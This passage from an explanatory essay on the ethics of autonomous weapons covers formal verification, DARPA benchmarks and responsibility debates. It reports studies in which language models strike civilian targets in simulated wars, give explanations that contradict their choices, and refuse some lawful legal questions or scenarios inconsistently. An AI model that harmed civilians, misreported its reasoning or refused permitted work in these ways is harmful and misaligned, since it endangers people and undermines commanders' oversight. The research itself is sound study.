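The first and third formulas favour the first scenario, and the second formula favours the second scenario. The ranking changes when the weight on force protection drops below about 46% (6/13), and the data can't show whether the right weight is above or below that. The second formula weights proportionality heavily because the expert's estimates for that score were further from the simulation's, not because he thought it more important.

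Akay and colleagues also say that casualties should count for less when they are high in every scenario. This is reasonable for choosing between options that would all kill about the same number of people, but a proportionality judgment must also consider not attacking at all. A weapon that used this method could disregard civilian deaths in places where every attack would cause many. Akay and colleagues want a commander to approve the scores beforehand and choose between the final options, but they add that an autonomous system could also use the method by itself to decide whether to fire.

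In Case B, someone would have to enter how many neighbours' lives silencing the mortar is worth. The machine may strike at once if the number is three or more, but must wait if it is two.

The machine also has to determine whether the neighbours have left. Suppose this is still uncertain after twenty minutes. If it fires and they are still there, three people die. If it waits another six minutes to make certain, an average of 0.9 more people die in the town, since a strike now would have a 90% chance of preventing the one death expected in that time. Counting only lives, it should wait if the chance that the neighbours are still at home is above 30% (3 × 0.3 = 0.9). A rule to fire only when certain could let the shelling go on for the whole hour, while a rule to fire at minute twenty would kill the family if they had gone back inside.

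### Proving that a shot is permissible

Arkin's governor blocks attacks that break a coded rule, whereas the robot that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed must prove that an act is permissible before doing it. The robot must also do whatever its deontic logic makes obligatory, to the extent that its duties don't conflict. If the logic yields no answer, the robot stops and consults its human overseers.

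The simplest version, standard deontic logic, has an operator O, where O *p* means that *p* ought to be the case. An act *p* is permissible if it isn't true that it ought not to happen, or ¬O ¬*p*. Two of the axioms matter here:

- O(*p* → *q*) → (O *p* → O *q*). If it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and *p* ought to be the case, then *q* ought to be the case too.
- O *p* → ¬O ¬*p*. If *p* ought to be the case, then it isn't true that its opposite ought to be.

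In Case A, let *s* mean that the man has surrendered and *f* that the machine fires:

1. *s* → O ¬*f*. If he has surrendered, the machine ought not to fire.
2. *s*. He has surrendered.
3. O ¬*f*. The machine ought not to fire (from 1 and 2).

Firing would be permissible only if ¬O ¬*f* were true, which contradicts line 3, so the machine holds its fire. If it can't tell whether he has surrendered, it can't assert line 2, so it can't prove that firing is forbidden. But it can't prove that firing is permissible either, so it still holds its fire.

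The method therefore gives the man the benefit of the doubt. But the machine couldn't fire on anyone without first proving that he hadn't surrendered, and it can rarely prove that with a camera. Engineers might add a rule that anyone who shows no recognised sign of surrender has not surrendered. The machine could then fight, but it might shoot the man waving his shirt.

Conflicting duties cause another problem. In Case B, the machine might have a duty to strike in order to protect the town and a duty not to strike in order to spare the neighbours. The second axiom rules out having both, so the machine's premises contradict each other and, as with God's order to Saul, it could prove anything. Engineers could avoid this by ranking the duties, but the logic doesn't determine which should come first.

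Bringsjord and colleagues admit that their method also struggles once someone has done wrong. They illustrate this with a paradox that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, about a surgeon who fails to operate. A military version could involve a machine that wounds a bystander. Let *w* mean that it wounds her and *m* that it calls a medic to the spot, which puts the medic in danger:

1. O ¬*w*. It ought not to wound her.
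2. O(¬*w* → ¬*m*). It ought to be that, if it doesn't wound her, it doesn't call a medic.
3. *w* → O *m*. If it wounds her, it ought to call a medic.
4. *w*. It has wounded her.
5. O ¬*m*. It ought not to call a medic (from 1 and 2, by the first axiom).
6. O *m*. It ought to call a medic (from 3 and 4).

Lines 5 and 6 contradict the second axiom, even though all four starting points are reasonable. Other deontic logics can handle such cases, and Bringsjord's team was working on adapting them. An army would need such a logic, because many duties in war arise only after something has gone wrong.

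No choice of logic can protect the machine from false inputs. If its vision software mistakes a telephone for a grenade, the machine may produce a valid proof that it is permitted to shoot the man holding the telephone. The risk of error also grows with the number of observations a proof relies on. If there are ten independent observations and each is 99% reliable, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is false.

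Bringsjord's team recommends against building robots for life-or-death situations unless experts can state the governing principles in clear English or another natural language. The proportionality rule might pass that test, since the Protocol states it in a sentence, but it contains no number for a machine to calculate with.

### What no program can decide

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that some moral choices are beyond any computer, even with perfect information. In their example, an engineer suspected of sabotage has written the software for a railway switch and hands over the code. A robot guard must release her if the software is safe, and detain her if any input would make the software send a train into a group of workers. One choice is clearly right and chance plays no part, but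 no program can choose correctly for every piece of software the engineer might have written.

The argument relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and no program can determine which in every case. If a program H could, someone could write a program D that takes any program's code as input and runs H to check whether that program would finish when given its own code. D then does the opposite of what H predicts. When D is given its own code, it runs forever if H outputs that it will finish, and it finishes if H outputs that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

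The engineer could hide any program inside the switch software and have the switch endanger the workers only if the hidden program finishes. A guard that always judged her software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem. Requiring her software to work quickly wouldn't help. The software could keep each run short by running the hidden program for only as many steps as the software's input is long, but the guard would still have to consider inputs of every length.

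Englert and his co-authors also give a military version, in which terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles and the army sends drones to land on suspicious ones and read their code. A drone must use deadly force if the code is malicious and must not otherwise, but no drone could always get this right.

This doesn't show much about ordinary combat. None of the four test cases requires a machine to analyse somebody else's program. Recognising a raised hand is difficult for other reasons, and better sensors can help. Englert and colleagues accept that the impossible cases may be rare and don't claim that a person would do better. If the inputs had a maximum length, a program could in principle test them all, though with 100 binary digits there would be about 10³⁰ to try. Designers can also choose which way a machine errs. A drone that fired only when it had proof of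 malicious code would never destroy a harmless vehicle, although it would let some dangerous ones go.

The argument matters more for weapons inspectors. No general-purpose checker can always determine whether a weapon's software could break a given rule. But a manufacturer can write software so that its compliance can be proved, and a computer can easily check a supplied proof. Englert's team would prefer that nobody build these weapons, but if states allow them, it wants manufacturers to provide such a proof with every one.

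They also worry that a government could cite their theorem to excuse a war crime as a mathematically unavoidable malfunction. That excuse would be weak if the government had bought software without a proof.

### Mission orders that a computer can check

The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, has a system that makes such proofs possible by limiting what a mission can contain. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a mission as a flow chart of goals. The robot can leave a goal because it has succeeded, has failed for good, or detects that continuing would break a constraint. The constraint exit can lead to a different goal from the failure exit, so a robot that is about to break a rule doesn't have to abandon its mission. For example, it might have to consult a human commander before using lethal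 force. Any loop in the chart needs a time limit, so that the mission always ends.

Planners write the mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language. Software translates it into ordinary program code and into a formal description. A computer can use that description to check that the chosen vehicles can achieve the goals and to prove that no path through the chart breaks a constraint. The team gave up an earlier version written in the programming language Prolog because it was potentially undecidable. They also think approaches based on deontic logic are hard to scale up.

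The ideas developed over years of work that included sea trials of underwater robots. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman gives example missions that include finding a sailor who has fallen overboard and escorting a refugee lifeboat. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* says the aim is to give commanders confidence that these machines "will not do what they are forbidden to do".

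The proofs depend on the large assumption that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to break a particular constraint. The formal description states this as a property called "canIdentify". In Case A, a planner would enter that the machine can identify a surrender, and the computer would treat this as a fact. It could then prove that the machine would spare the man with his hands up, even if the camera couldn't tell his hands from his rifle. The check is still useful because it could catch a planner who forgot to include a branch for surrender, or who chose a vehicle that can't detect one.

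A newer programme called CLARA may eventually reduce the need for this assumption. It is run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot research for the US military, and aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so closely that people can verify the result by proof (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*).

### ASIMOV

Another DARPA programme, named after Isaac Asimov, tries to measure how well autonomous weapons follow ethical rules. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the call for proposals, set out a 24-month effort to score the ethical difficulty of a situation and a weapon's readiness to deal with it. It modelled the scoring on the "technology readiness levels" that engineers have used since the 1970s. The scores would cover the Defense Department's five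 principles, that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA stressed that it was not building weapons or writing their software.

In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, which went to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales, where Akay and his co-authors work. Kitware (2024) valued its contract at $3.9 million. The New Republic reported that DARPA had budgeted $5 million for the programme in 2024 and $22 million in 2025.

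A philosopher from a rejected team complained to the magazine that Raytheon, now part of RTX, would work out the ethics of weapons it was going to make. When the magazine asked Peter Asaro, who campaigns for arms control of robots, whether it worried him that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he said, "they do anyway". The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

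Even a successful benchmark would leave out some of what the moral frameworks require. On its *ASIMOV* page, DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme. In Case D, the commander intends to protect an invading army, so a machine that protected it efficiently and harmed no civilians might score very well.

In January 2026, the page still described ASIMOV as under way, and DARPA does not appear to have published final results. One published benchmark probably came out of the programme. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) doesn't name ASIMOV, but it acknowledges DARPA funding and uses the readiness levels from the call for proposals, and several of the researchers work at Kitware. They broke the five principles down into 43 attributes, then 121 kinds of behaviour, and finally 135 things that a computer can observe in a simulation, such as whether a drone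 detects a particular vehicle.

A drone's score can mislead a buyer who looks at nothing else, because failing a check can raise it. A failed check drops out of the score and lowers a separate confidence figure instead. In a worked example, a drone that passes every check scores 30 with 100% confidence. When it fails the easiest check, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67%.

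Diller and colleagues tested the benchmark on a simulated drone that searched for military targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 versions of the scene that varied the number and distance of civilians. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets for attack when bystanders were nearby, even in the easiest scenes, and the team concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present. The drone had already recognised the bystanders, so better cameras would not have fixed this.

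## How language models behave in simulated combat

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a huge amount of text, including treaties, military manuals, war memoirs and arguments about all of them. Engineers don't write the laws of war into it. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and to decline some requests. A commander who wanted it to apply a moral framework could tell it to in ordinary English, without having the framework translated into code. But nobody can read the finished model line by line to see what it will do, so researchers have to test it. So far they have mostly cast models as commanders or advisers, not as the software inside a weapon.

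### Knowing the rules

Language models do well in written exams on the laws of war. For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to turn US military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. Of the 20 models with published scores, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 did best, with 95.4% correct, and the small model Mistral 7B did worst, with 81.1%. Random guessing would have scored about a third.

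One question describes an important target whose destruction will probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer restates the legal rules on proportionality and precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian death rules out the attack and that civilian deaths don't matter. A model can answer correctly by recognising the wording of the rule, without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Other questions are about paperwork, such as a general's financial disclosures. Scores were lower on the treatment of prisoners and on moral reasoning.

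A high score on this exam does not guarantee that a model will avoid civilian targets in simulated combat. GPT-4o tied for first place, but in a different experiment it attacked civilian targets in about a third of its simulated wars.

### Choosing targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 with each of three models. Each simulation had six imaginary nations, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each nation chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on plainly civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Another five were strikes on "dual-use" targets, such as railway stations and power plants, which may or may not be lawful.

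| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The percentages are shares of simulations, not of strikes. In each simulation, six nations chose three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. Civilian strikes were about 1.4% of Llama's choices and under 0.4% of Gemini's. Random choices would have produced 42 civilian strikes per simulation, so the models were clearly avoiding civilian targets. But in a long war, even a small rate leads to unlawful attacks.

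The attacks also became more harmful as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each type of target an expected number of civilian deaths, such as 210 for a hospital, based on three real attacks. The average for strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This rise would not show up in a test made of separate, single questions.

Drinkall acknowledges that the design may have encouraged aggression, because half of the 30 options were strikes. No human officers played the same game, so the results don't show whether people would have done better.

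*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real wars since 1945, with the names removed. Each model commanded one side and wrote its own plans. Many scenarios resemble Case B, with human shields or a military target next to a protected building. Experts in military law turned the legal rules into checklists, which three language models used to mark the plans.

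| Model | Legal compliance when it answered | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The bottom three models are small enough to run on a laptop, so they are closest to what an army could put in a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio. Compressing them to save memory and time made them worse. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, and it still took 17 seconds to decide.

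Disproportionate force made up 38% of violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%, and the use of restricted weapons 11%. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The leading models mostly made subtler errors, such as misjudging proportionality when several objectives conflicted.

Many of the violations look like oversights. Models that named the relevant legal limits more often also complied with them more often. Five models that could reason at length before answering complied more often when they did, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything.

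That might not help if the model has been misled about the facts. When the researchers replaced 40% of the tactical information with conflicting reports, Claude's score for the quality of its tactics fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction, which would help an enemy who planted false evidence.

The marking adds some uncertainty because three of the models tested, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also the judges. Each agreed with human experts in 85% to 93% of 27 sample cases, so a gap of three or four points between two models may not reflect a real difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better.

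### Refusing and obeying the law

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines to plan an attack, while a compliance score measures how lawful its plans are when it agrees. A model that refuses to discuss a strike near a hospital harms no patients, but its refusal doesn't show what it would recommend if it agreed to a reworded request. The word "strike" may have triggered the refusal regardless of the hospital.

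Across all nine models, refusal and legal compliance tend to rise together, perhaps because the developers of the larger models did more safety training of every kind. The small models hardly ever refused and also broke the law most often, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that refusal and compliance are "completely decoupled". But a buyer choosing among the three leading models could not use one figure to predict the other. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 25 of the 136 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 11, yet Claude had the higher compliance score.

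The refusals also varied by region. Although the violence was similar, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union. A pacifist machine would refuse both, and a machine that rejected only unlawful orders would judge whether each order was lawful, regardless of region. These refusals probably reflect what the companies considered politically sensitive.

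No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions in the ARMOR exam, partly because Johns and colleagues had screened the questions for violence. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined some questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of phrases like "hostile intent", and one Qwen model declined questions about the law of neutrality. Whatever one thinks of refusing to fight, an adviser that does not answer such questions is of little use to an officer trying to obey the law.

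A model could score 100% on legal compliance and still recommend killing the bathing soldier in Case C, or plan the invaders' battle in Case D, because the law leaves those cases open. A commander who wanted more restraint would have to give the model another framework.

### Telling a model which framework to use

Without such an instruction, models mix frameworks. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The study sorted the models' reasons into eight consequentialist types, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological ones, such as treating everyone equally.

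When models reasoned before deciding, about 53% of their reasons were consequentialist, compared with about 62% when they decided first and explained afterwards. Models that reasoned first also saved the larger group more often. The explanation a model gives after a decision may therefore be a poor guide to how it decided, which matters to anyone investigating why a machine fired.

The mix of reasons also depended on the dilemma, with every model giving more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological ones when they were equal. Many people do the same, but a commander using a "Kantian" model would want to be sure it stayed Kantian when the group sizes changed.

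In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to set the moral framework of 14 models by telling them they were ethics experts guided by one of nine principles, or by none. They gave the models 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley. With no principle, the models pulled the lever 66% of the time. This rose to 82% under utilitarianism and 80% under virtue ethics, and fell to 63% under deontology, 37% when they were told to follow the law and 31% when they were told to put family first.

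Instructions can change decisions considerably, but the instruction to follow deontology made almost no difference, partly because of the dilemmas chosen. Some involve lobsters and the *Mona Lisa*. In another, pulling the lever saves five people but costs the person who pulls it his life savings, and a Kantian could pull it as readily as a utilitarian.

The models also applied deontology inconsistently. Their explanations contradicted their answers 14% of the time under deontology, compared with 5% under utilitarianism. A model often stated a rule against harming innocent people and then chose by counting lives. A weapon that did this in Case B would kill the neighbours even though its stated rule forbade it.

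None of the nine principles was religious. A religious instruction would have to do more than name a religion, because a model told only to follow Christian ethics could follow either pacifism or just war teaching. As with the divine-command machine, whoever wrote the fuller instruction would largely determine the result.

### Changing a model from the inside

Anyone who can type to a model can try to contradict its instructions, so a developer might prefer to alter its internal activity, which the user can't reach. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that the developer adds to a layer's numbers to push the model towards some kind of behaviour.

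In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) tested whether such vectors can make a model Kantian or utilitarian. In its simplest version, their method works like this:

1. Give the model 64 moral dilemmas with a neutral instruction to decide and explain why. For each one, record the numbers at layer 20 of 32 when the model reaches the end of the prompt.
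2. Repeat this with an instruction to apply Kantian ethics, including a definition.
3. For each dilemma, subtract the neutral numbers from the Kantian ones. The average difference gives the Kantian vector.
4. Build a utilitarian vector in the same way.
5. Give the model a new dilemma with only the neutral instruction, and add one of the vectors at layer 20 while it writes its answer.
6. Have another language model score the answer from 0 to 1 for Kantian reasoning, and again for utilitarian reasoning.

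Researchers usually compare a steered answer with an unsteered one, or with one steered with a random vector. Xu and Sun compared each vector with the vector for the competing ethical theory. If the Kantian vector installs Kantian ethics, replacing it with the utilitarian one should change the Kantian score substantially.

Ordinary instructions passed this test. Switching from one framework's instruction to the other's changed a score by 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the model. Switching vectors changed it by at most about 0.05, below the 0.08 that Xu and Sun had set as the smallest useful effect. At the stronger of two settings, 5% to 31% of the paired answers were identical word for word.

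Simple algebra shows why. Any two vectors *K* and *U* can be split into a shared part, *s* = (*K* + *U*)/2, and a difference, *d* = (*K* − *U*)/2, so that *K* = *s* + *d* and *U* = *s* − *d*. For example, if *K* is (4, 1) and *U* is (4, −1), then *s* is (4, 0) and *d* is (0, 1), and *d* makes up 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length. In the three models that Xu and Sun tested, *d* made up 5% to 8%. The shared part closely matched the effect of asking the model to apply some unnamed ethical framework. Either vector therefore mostly produces general ethical reasoning, with only a slight push towards the framework it is named after.

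The method can work for other traits. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone have less in common, and at twice their normal strength they moved answers in opposite directions. Using *d* alone also helped with the ethical frameworks. At higher strengths, it had 25% to 40% of the effect of an instruction, but increasing the strength further made the answers less coherent or less accurate.

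An army might test a Kantian vector by checking whether the model's answers had become more Kantian. On the few dilemmas that Xu and Sun used to set up their experiment, three vectors passed a test of that kind even though the rival vector did nearly as well. Anyone buying a weapon with a particular morality would therefore need to test the rival vector too.

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) report more success in *Where Paths Split*. They looked for places inside a model where shared processing divides into utilitarian and deontological branches, and then suppressed one branch. They report that this shifts the model's reasoning towards the other framework and that a finer adjustment can set the balance between the two. Their main measures are whether the answer names utilitarianism or deontology and how likely the model is to use each word, though they also report support from human raters.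 Xu and Sun gave credit only for applying a framework, not for naming it, so the two results may be compatible.

It isn't clear how separately models represent the frameworks. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to read moral judgments from the internal activity of six models. A classifier trained on deontology partly worked on virtue ethics, while one trained on common-sense morality failed on questions of justice. This suggests that models represent morality as several overlapping patterns rather than a single scale from good to bad, but the classifiers were partly responding to the wording of the test questions.

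Both steering experiments used open models with six to nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. These models are small by current standards, though a drone might carry one of that size. The dilemmas came from everyday life and general ethics tests, not combat. Xu and Sun scored the models' reasons, not their decisions. In Case A, a model could explain in flawless Kantian terms why it must not sacrifice the man with his hands up for others' safety, and still recommend shooting him.

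## Whether a person must make the decision to kill

Even if engineers one day build a machine that always acts on the right principles, many people would still object to letting it decide whom to kill, for reasons that better decisions would not address. Some want a person to answer for every death in war. Others think a killing can't be justified unless whoever decided on it understood the reasons for it.

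### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew they were surrendering and bombed them anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that in the machine's case there is nobody to try, a problem that philosophers call a responsibility gap. His argument has five steps:

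1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for the bombing, because a machine that learns from experience can make choices they didn't predict and couldn't control.
3. The commander can't either, because her orders influenced the machine but did not determine its choice of target.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it.
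5. Armies therefore may not use such machines.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect. He thinks an army owes its enemies at least a person who will answer for killing them, and owes their relatives an explanation. He accepts that every war includes some accidental deaths for which nobody can answer, and objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. The requirement covers lawful killings as well as crimes, so it would apply even to a machine that never broke a rule.

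The second step has exceptions. Programmers are responsible for the results of their own carelessness, and if the makers warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong people, whoever deployed it anyway is responsible. But Sparrow compares careful programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

Many officers would dispute the third step, because someone who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land off target, and launching an autonomous weapon may seem no different. Sparrow accepts the comparison for existing weapons. He thinks it will fail for machines that really choose their own targets, because the commander would then take the blame for a choice she didn't control. His argument therefore depends partly on a prediction about how independent the machines will become.

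For the fourth step, Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks and destroying it. None of these would count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier. Making machines punishable would therefore remove one of the main reasons for sending them in place of soldiers. Arkin's ethical adaptor, which simulates guilt, might keep a robot from repeating a crime, but it would not punish anyone for the crime already committed.

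### Simpson and Müller's reply

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too immature to take the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They think Joseph Kony and his lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings that followed when his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa. Likewise, anyone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is negligent.

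That answers Sparrow if the commander sent out a machine she knew to be unfit. But the machine may have passed every test, giving her good reason to trust it. Simpson and Müller borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering. It is how reliable a system has to be, given its benefits, its costs and who bears the risk. Suppose a bridge has a weight limit of five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

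For autonomous weapons, governments would set the tolerance level and inspect the machines, engineers would build them to meet that level, and commanders would use them only in the conditions it covered. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their duty and a machine still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame, though somebody might owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect.

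Simpson and Müller concede part of Sparrow's point, since some civilians would die through nobody's fault. They think that is acceptable if the weapon exposes the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows.

Simpson and Müller consider how a policy distributes risk as well as how many lives it saves. Suppose each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which means 40 expected deaths. One policy cuts everyone's risk to 1 in 1 million, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts it to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, leaving 11. Simpson and Müller reject the second policy because it endangers a million people for the benefit of others. They think autonomous weapons can avoid this unfairness because enemy civilians would be safer too, although the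 army's own soldiers would gain most.

An average could hide the same unfairness, though. Suppose an all-human force would expose each of 1,000 villagers to a 1% chance of death, for ten expected deaths. A machine reduces the risk to 0.2% for 950 of them. The other 50 are shepherds, and each faces a 5% risk because the machine often mistakes their crooks for rifles. Expected deaths fall to 4.4, but the shepherds are in five times as much danger as before. Simpson and Müller's standard would require a regulator to reject this machine, so tests need to measure the risk to each group, including surrendering soldiers, the victims in Sparrow's example.

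The condition about keeping risk as low as possible could also require a human operator. If having a person check each target would prevent more deaths, an army that omitted this check would not be taking every reasonable precaution.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a sufficiently senior person could also close the gap by agreeing beforehand to answer for whatever the machine did. Sparrow thinks it's unfair to blame a commander for something she couldn't control, but it seems less unfair if she volunteered, just as it's fair for a bank to collect from someone who guaranteed a friend's loan.

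Guilt is harder to transfer than debt. A mother who served her son's sentence for murder would not become the murderer, and the victim's family might feel that justice had not been done. Accepting responsibility in advance is therefore a better basis for compensation or dismissal from office than for a criminal conviction.

A law could also make the state or the manufacturer pay for every wrongful death, whoever was at fault. Simpson and Müller note that this might encourage safer designs. But if the payments were small compared with the cost of the war, an army could treat them as one more expense.

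### Acting for the right reasons

A different argument would apply even if someone were held responsible for every death. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who takes no pleasure in killing and obeys all the rules, but never treats the harm he does to others as a reason against an act. Most people would prefer that an army send an equally effective soldier who took that harm seriously. Purves and his co-authors think we have the same kind of reason to prefer a person to a machine.

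One reply is that people owe their enemies good treatment but not good motives. If a soldier spares the man in Case A only because he fears a court martial, we may think less of the soldier, but the man he spared has no grounds for complaint. Armies don't dismiss soldiers for obeying the law out of fear. Purves and his co-authors could answer that they claim to have given only one reason against the machine, but that reason might be outweighed if the machine killed noticeably fewer civilians.

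A commander who launches the machine can also have good reasons, such as saving a town, and be fully aware of what it means to kill the attackers. But her reasons concern the attack as a whole, and she can't have a reason for killing a particular man if she doesn't know he exists.

The frameworks differ over whether reliability would be enough:

| Framework | Could a reliable machine decide alone? | Main reason |
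|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Yes, if the total results were better | Only results matter, including any effect on the number of wars |
| Laws of war | Disputed | Lieblich and Benvenisti think officials must consider each case as it arises |
| Kantian ethics | Disputed | Ulgen objects on principle, but Kahn would allow it in some just wars |
| Virtue ethics | Probably not | A machine can copy mercy but not feel it |
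| Catholic teaching | No | Moral judgment needs a conscience |
| Jewish law | Disputed | Berman wants a human agent, while Navon puts saving lives first |
| Islamic law | Perhaps | A machine has no legal capacity, but its user's intention may be enough |
| Hindu ethics | Perhaps | The duty to fight belongs to the warrior, not to his weapon |
| Soka Gakkai's Buddhism | No | People must not delegate decisions about human life |

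A consequentialist who wants a human operator today would remove the operator if she began to block more good attacks than bad ones. The Catholic Church would keep the operator even in that case. A pacifist would object to the killing regardless of who or what made the decision.

### What human control requires

Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, argues that people can be responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. Human control means that a person has the information, time and power to authorise, question or stop a particular use of force. Whether people want this control for safety or on principle, they need it to exist in practice.

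To make the decision, the person needs to know at least what the weapon treats as a target, who else is in the area, how the weapon tends to fail, and how long her information will remain true. In Case B, for example, three neighbours are next door for only twenty minutes.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN expert group asked states in 2025 whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. A commander in Case B could do this by authorising the strike in advance. In Case A, she could set the machine to spare anyone who surrendered, but she couldn't consider this man, because he raised his hands after the launch. Indirect control may be enough for attacks on warships in an empty sea, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a person must decide on each death.

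The operator also needs time to check each target. Suppose she has to judge 80 an hour, the pace Schwarz and Renic warn about, and the software is wrong about one in 20. If she approved everything, she would authorise four mistaken attacks an hour, and because 19 out of 20 approvals would be correct, she might never become suspicious. If a proper check took three minutes, 80 targets would take her four hours, so the army would have to employ four operators or attack a quarter as many targets.

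Sparrow predicted in 2007 that armies would not keep requiring human approval for long, because battles are getting faster, enemies can jam the link to the operator, and a weapon that needs approval may lose to one that doesn't. He also pointed out that approval doesn't always solve the problem of responsibility. A fighter pilot may have to rely on a display in which software has already marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, the pilot fires based on a crucial judgment that someone or something else made.

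Nominal human approval can be worse than none, because it provides someone to blame who had no real chance to prevent the mistake. An army could test whether approval is only nominal by inserting false targets into the system's recommendations during exercises and counting how many its operators reject.

### The Martens clause

No treaty states that a person must make each decision to kill. Opponents of autonomous weapons, including the Holy See, often argue for this requirement by citing the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and the public conscience. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, when delegates could not agree on whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters. The 1977 Protocol repeats the clause and applies it to combatants as well as civilians, so the clause could in principle protect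 the bathing soldier in Case C.

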